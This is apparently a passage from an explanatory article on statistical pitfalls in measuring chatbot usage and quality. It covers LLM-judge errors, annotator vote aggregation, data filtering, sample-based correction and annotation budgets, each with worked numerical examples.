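Labelling errors also affect comparisons of quality. In an invented example, chatbot A fails in 20% of conversations and chatbot B in 10%. An LLM judge has a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.1 for failures.

| | True failure rate | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 20% | 0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 24% |
| Chatbot B | 10% | 0.8 × 10% + 0.1 × 90% = 17% |

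The gap shrinks from ten points to seven. Statisticians call this attenuation. The true gap is multiplied by recall minus the false-positive rate, which is 0.7 here. Chatbot B fails half as often as A but appears to fail about 70% as often. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the smaller gap takes about 520 conversations per chatbot, compared with about 200 if the judge made no errors.

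If the judge makes errors at the same rates for both chatbots, it will rank them correctly given enough data. Different error rates are more dangerous because they can make equal failure rates look unequal. Suppose that chatbot B fails in 10% of conversations in any language, but the judge's false-positive rate is 0.25 on mixed-language text, perhaps because it mistakes normal code-switching for garbled output. The observed failure rate is 17% for users who write in one language and 0.8 × 10% + 0.25 × 90%, or 30.5%, for users who mix languages. A developer would wrongly conclude that the chatbot fails bilingual users nearly twice as often.

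The opposite error, missing failures, can hide a real problem. If the chatbot failed in 20% of mixed-language conversations, and the judge detected only 40% of those failures while keeping its usual false-positive rate of 10%, the observed failure rate would be 16%. The chatbot would then appear to serve bilingual users slightly better than everyone else.

Such errors can also reverse the ranking of two chatbots with different users. Suppose that 60% of chatbot B's conversations mix languages, while a competitor fails 15% of the time and serves only people who write in one language. With the higher false-positive rate on mixed text, B's observed failure rate is 25% and the competitor's is 20.5%. Collecting more conversations would only make the analyst more confident in the wrong ranking. Choosing the wrong LLM judge makes such errors more likely.

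Measured quality also depends on the choice of conversations. Suh and Chang trained language models to imitate the users in different public corpora, then had these simulated users test chatbots. The chatbots' measured performance, and the gaps between them, varied substantially with the corpus used to train the simulated users. One chatbot's lead over another may therefore shrink or grow on a different corpus, even without labelling errors.

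Some comparisons are robust to labelling errors. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's classifier was very accurate on coursework (F1 about 0.95). In India, coursework made up 26% of women's conversations and 18% of men's, and this was the only gender gap in purpose that remained significant after they corrected for testing many differences at once. With labels this accurate, the classifier would have to make far more errors for one gender than for the other to produce an eight-point gap. The gap is still uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 15 points, mainly because the sample included only 127 women from India.

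### How votes become a win rate

Developers often summarise preference labels as a win rate, the share of prompts on which model A's reply beats model B's. When several annotators judge each prompt, the win rate depends on how the developer combines their votes.

Suppose that 55% of annotators prefer model A on every prompt. If one randomly chosen annotator judges each prompt, A wins 55% of the time. If five annotators judge each prompt and the majority decides, A wins whenever at least three of them choose it:

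10 × 0.55³ × 0.45² + 5 × 0.55⁴ × 0.45 + 0.55⁵ = 0.59

With 25 annotators per prompt, A wins about 69% of the time, and with enough annotators it nearly always wins, even though people's preferences stay the same. On the Bradley-Terry scale that developers use for reward models, the difference between the two models' scores is 0.20 for single votes and 0.38 for majorities of five, so A's lead appears almost twice as large with majorities.

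Keeping only the prompts on which all five annotators agree exaggerates the lead further. All five would choose A on 5.0% of prompts and B on 1.8%, so A would win 73% of the unanimous prompts, which make up only 7% of the total.

Majority voting changes A's win rate little when annotators mostly agree on each prompt but their preference varies between prompts. If everyone prefers A on 55% of prompts and B on the other 45%, A wins 55% of the time however many annotators vote. Majority voting can also reverse a lead. Suppose that 90% of annotators prefer A on four prompts out of ten, perhaps the programming questions, and only 30% prefer it on the other six. A gets 54% of single votes, but it wins only 49% of prompts when five annotators vote on each, and 40% with very large panels.

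A developer who wants to know how often a random user would prefer A should count single votes. Majority votes are needed to find out how many kinds of prompt there are on which most people prefer A, and they should come from many annotators where opinion is nearly even. A published win rate of 59% could come from a 55% preference or a 59% one, depending on how the votes were combined, so the report should state the number of annotators per prompt and the rule for combining their votes.

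### What filters remove

Filtering conversations before or after labelling changes a usage statistic. In an invented log of 1,000 conversations, 200 are personal and 800 are about work. Annotators disagree on 40% of the personal conversations and 10% of the work ones, so an analyst who drops the disputed conversations removes 80 of each. That leaves 840 conversations, of which 120 are personal, so the personal share falls from 20% to 14%. Annotators agree on all the remaining conversations, but these come from people whose conversations are easy to classify.

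*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* kept only conversations tagged English, then excluded those in which the chatbot refused immediately and there was nothing further to analyse. It also excluded conversations that WildChat's own tags marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, which included requests too ambiguous to categorise. These exclusions make sense for a study of how ordinary exchanges go wrong. But refusing a harmless question can be a failure, and chatbots are probably more likely to misunderstand ambiguous requests than clear ones. The study's 63% failure rate therefore can't be read as the rate for all English conversations in WildChat.

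Filtering for work has an even larger effect. Anka Reuel of Stanford and Shayne Longpre, a recent MIT graduate, led the AI Observatory, a project to check companies' accounts of how people use chatbots. Guo reports in *We still don’t know how people are really using AI* that the team combined seven existing datasets into 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 users and 52 models, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, from 2023 to 2025. According to MINT Research's AI news digest, *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026), the annotations cover 145 features, such as topic, style of interaction and sensitive use.

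Anthropic had used a rule to select work-related conversations for its Economic Index, a series of reports on AI and the economy. The team then applied that rule to this collection and found that it would have removed 48% of the conversations. MINT Research gives three figures for the removed conversations and compares them with "Anthropic's analysis", which probably means the conversations that the rule would keep. If so, the shares for the whole collection can be calculated from those for the removed and kept conversations.

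| Content | Removed by the filter | Kept | Whole collection (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and relationships | 44.2% | 31.2% | about 37% |
| Harassment and hate | 27.5% | 5.7% | about 16% |
| Sexual content | 16.7% | 2.4% | about 9% |

The filter would lower the share of health and relationship topics by about a sixth, harassment and hate by two thirds, and sexual content by three quarters. A reader who took the filtered figures to describe all chatbot use would underestimate sensitive use far more than everyday personal use.

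Anthropic told Guo that its reports follow the specific questions of its research teams and that independent research matters. OpenAI did not respond. Someone studying jobs does have good reason to leave out role-play and arguments with a partner. MINT Research also notes that the January 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index classified 46% of consumer conversations as work-related and counted educational and personal use separately. The problem arises when readers quote a report about work as if it covered everything people do with chatbots.

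Labels for work are also broader than they sound. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched each of a million Claude conversations to the most relevant of nearly 20,000 tasks in a US government database of occupations. They reported that 37.2% of the conversations matched tasks from computer and mathematical occupations. They warn that a user whose conversation matches an occupation's task may not work in that occupation. A question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or from someone planning dinner, and both count towards a dietitian's tasks. The figures show which occupations' tasks people bring to Claude, and only indirectly how much people in those occupations use it.

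When studies exclude different data, they can also make companies' chatbots look more different than they are. The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT* concluded that people use ChatGPT mostly for writing and help with decisions, while Claude is heavily used for coding and business automation. The difference is probably partly real. But OpenAI's study covered only consumer plans. It left out business and education accounts and the API, through which companies build chatbots into their own software, so it could not have found much business automation in ChatGPT however common it was.

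The Observatory's own figures also depend on its sources. People who donate or share conversations may hold back embarrassing ones, so sensitive use could be more common than even the unfiltered figures suggest. But Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* argues that public datasets lean towards casual use. If so, the same filter would remove a smaller share of a company's real traffic. Checking either claim requires access to the companies' logs. Anthropic has begun to offer limited access through a pilot in which three outside institutions used its privacy-preserving analysis tool to run their own studies of Claude use.

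The mix of sources is a particular problem when comparing models. The Observatory found more coding with Claude, more social interaction and role-play with Gemini, more homework with ChatGPT, and more news, politics and misinformation with Grok. Some of its Grok conversations come from a collection of publicly shared chats, and people may be more likely to share an argument about politics than a debugging session. Suh and Chang used the Observatory's categories to compare two of its sources, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. About 13% of the conversations in one would have to serve a different function to match the mix in the other, compared with about 1% for two random halves of the same dataset. When conversations with two models come from different sources, part of the difference between them could be due to the sources.

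### Correcting with a labelled sample

The best general remedy is to have people label a random sample of the same log and use it to correct the classifier's total. In the invented check of 1,000 conversations for the label "health", 67% of the conversations given the label deserved it, and so did 2.3% of the others. If the classifier gives the label to 12% of a log of a million conversations, the corrected share is:

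0.12 × 0.67 + 0.88 × 0.023 = 0.10

The 95% interval runs from about 8.7% to 11.3%. An analyst who ignored the classifier and counted health conversations among the 1,000 would also get 10%, with an interval from 8.1% to 11.9%. The million automatic labels therefore improve the estimate about as much as labelling 950 more conversations by hand would. That improvement is useful and cheap, but much smaller than one might expect from a million labels.

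The correction works only if the sample resembles the log, which is doubtful when OpenAI uses WildChat to check labels for ChatGPT. An old sample may also be unrepresentative if error rates have changed since it was labelled, as they seem to have done for Expressing. If annotators set ambiguous conversations aside, the sample no longer covers them. The correction also moves the total towards the one the annotators would have produced, so if they all mistake misleading answers about antibiotics for helpful ones, the corrected failure rate will be too low.

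Error rates can differ by language, so each group needs its own sample. In the invented example with a false-positive rate of 0.25 on mixed-language text, an analyst who knows that rate and the recall of 0.8 can recover the true failure rate from the observed 30.5%: (0.305 − 0.25) / (0.8 − 0.25) = 0.10. But this calculation is very unstable when the rates come from small samples. If the false-positive rate comes from only 50 successful conversations, the corrected failure rate of 10% is uncertain by about 20 points in either direction, even if recall is known exactly. The analyst would do better to count the failures directly in a random sample of 56 mixed-language conversations, 50 of them successful, which would give an estimate uncertain by about eight points.

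If 5% of the conversations in a log are mixed-language, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about 50 of them. Researchers can draw several hundred more and give mixed-language conversations less weight in the overall total. These extra conversations are hard to find, because language detectors miss much of the mixing, and the ones they do find may not be typical.

### Including the annotators in the interval

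Most published confidence intervals account for the choice of conversations but not the choice of annotators. Suppose three annotators divide 10,000 conversations at random among themselves and label 30% of them "distressed". The usual interval is plus or minus about one percentage point. But if annotators' personal rates typically differ from the average by ten points, because some are stricter than others, another three annotators could easily have labelled 24% or 36% as distressed. Including this variation widens the interval to plus or minus about 11 points. Labelling more conversations would not narrow it, but using 30 annotators would reduce it to about four points.

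Researchers can build such an interval with the bootstrap by resampling annotators as well as conversations. This works poorly with three annotators, because three people reveal little about how much annotators vary in general. It also can't reveal a mistake that the whole pool shares. Labels also vary between LLM classifiers, as they did for the companion chats. Relabelling part of the log with a second model or a reworded prompt gives a rough idea of how much a percentage depends on the choice of labeller.

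### More conversations or more annotators for each

With a fixed budget, researchers have to choose between labelling many conversations once and labelling fewer conversations several times. For an average, such as the share of all votes that go to model A, the answer follows from a formula:

variance of the average = variance between prompts / number of prompts + variance within prompts / number of labels

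The variance between prompts reflects how much A's popularity differs between prompts, and the variance within prompts reflects how much people disagree about the same prompt. The budget fixes the number of labels, so only the first term can change, and it shrinks as the number of prompts grows. The table assumes 3,000 labels, each from a different person. A's share of the vote averages 50% and has a standard deviation of 30 points between prompts.

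| Prompts | Annotators for each prompt | 95% interval for A's average share |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 | ±1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 3 | ±2.3 points |
| 600 | 5 | ±2.8 points |
| 100 | 30 | ±6.1 points |

One label per prompt gives the most precise average, but it can't show which prompts divide people. Finding out what most people prefer on a particular prompt can take a large panel. If 70% of people prefer A, a panel of 15 will have a majority for A about 95% of the time. If only 55% do, reaching the same reliability takes a panel of about 270.

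The number of annotators also matters. If three people supplied all 3,000 labels, their personal tastes could affect the average more than any choice in the table. A sensible compromise for a usage study is to spend most of the budget on labelling many conversations once each, have several people label a random subset of a few hundred, and use as many annotators as the project can train.
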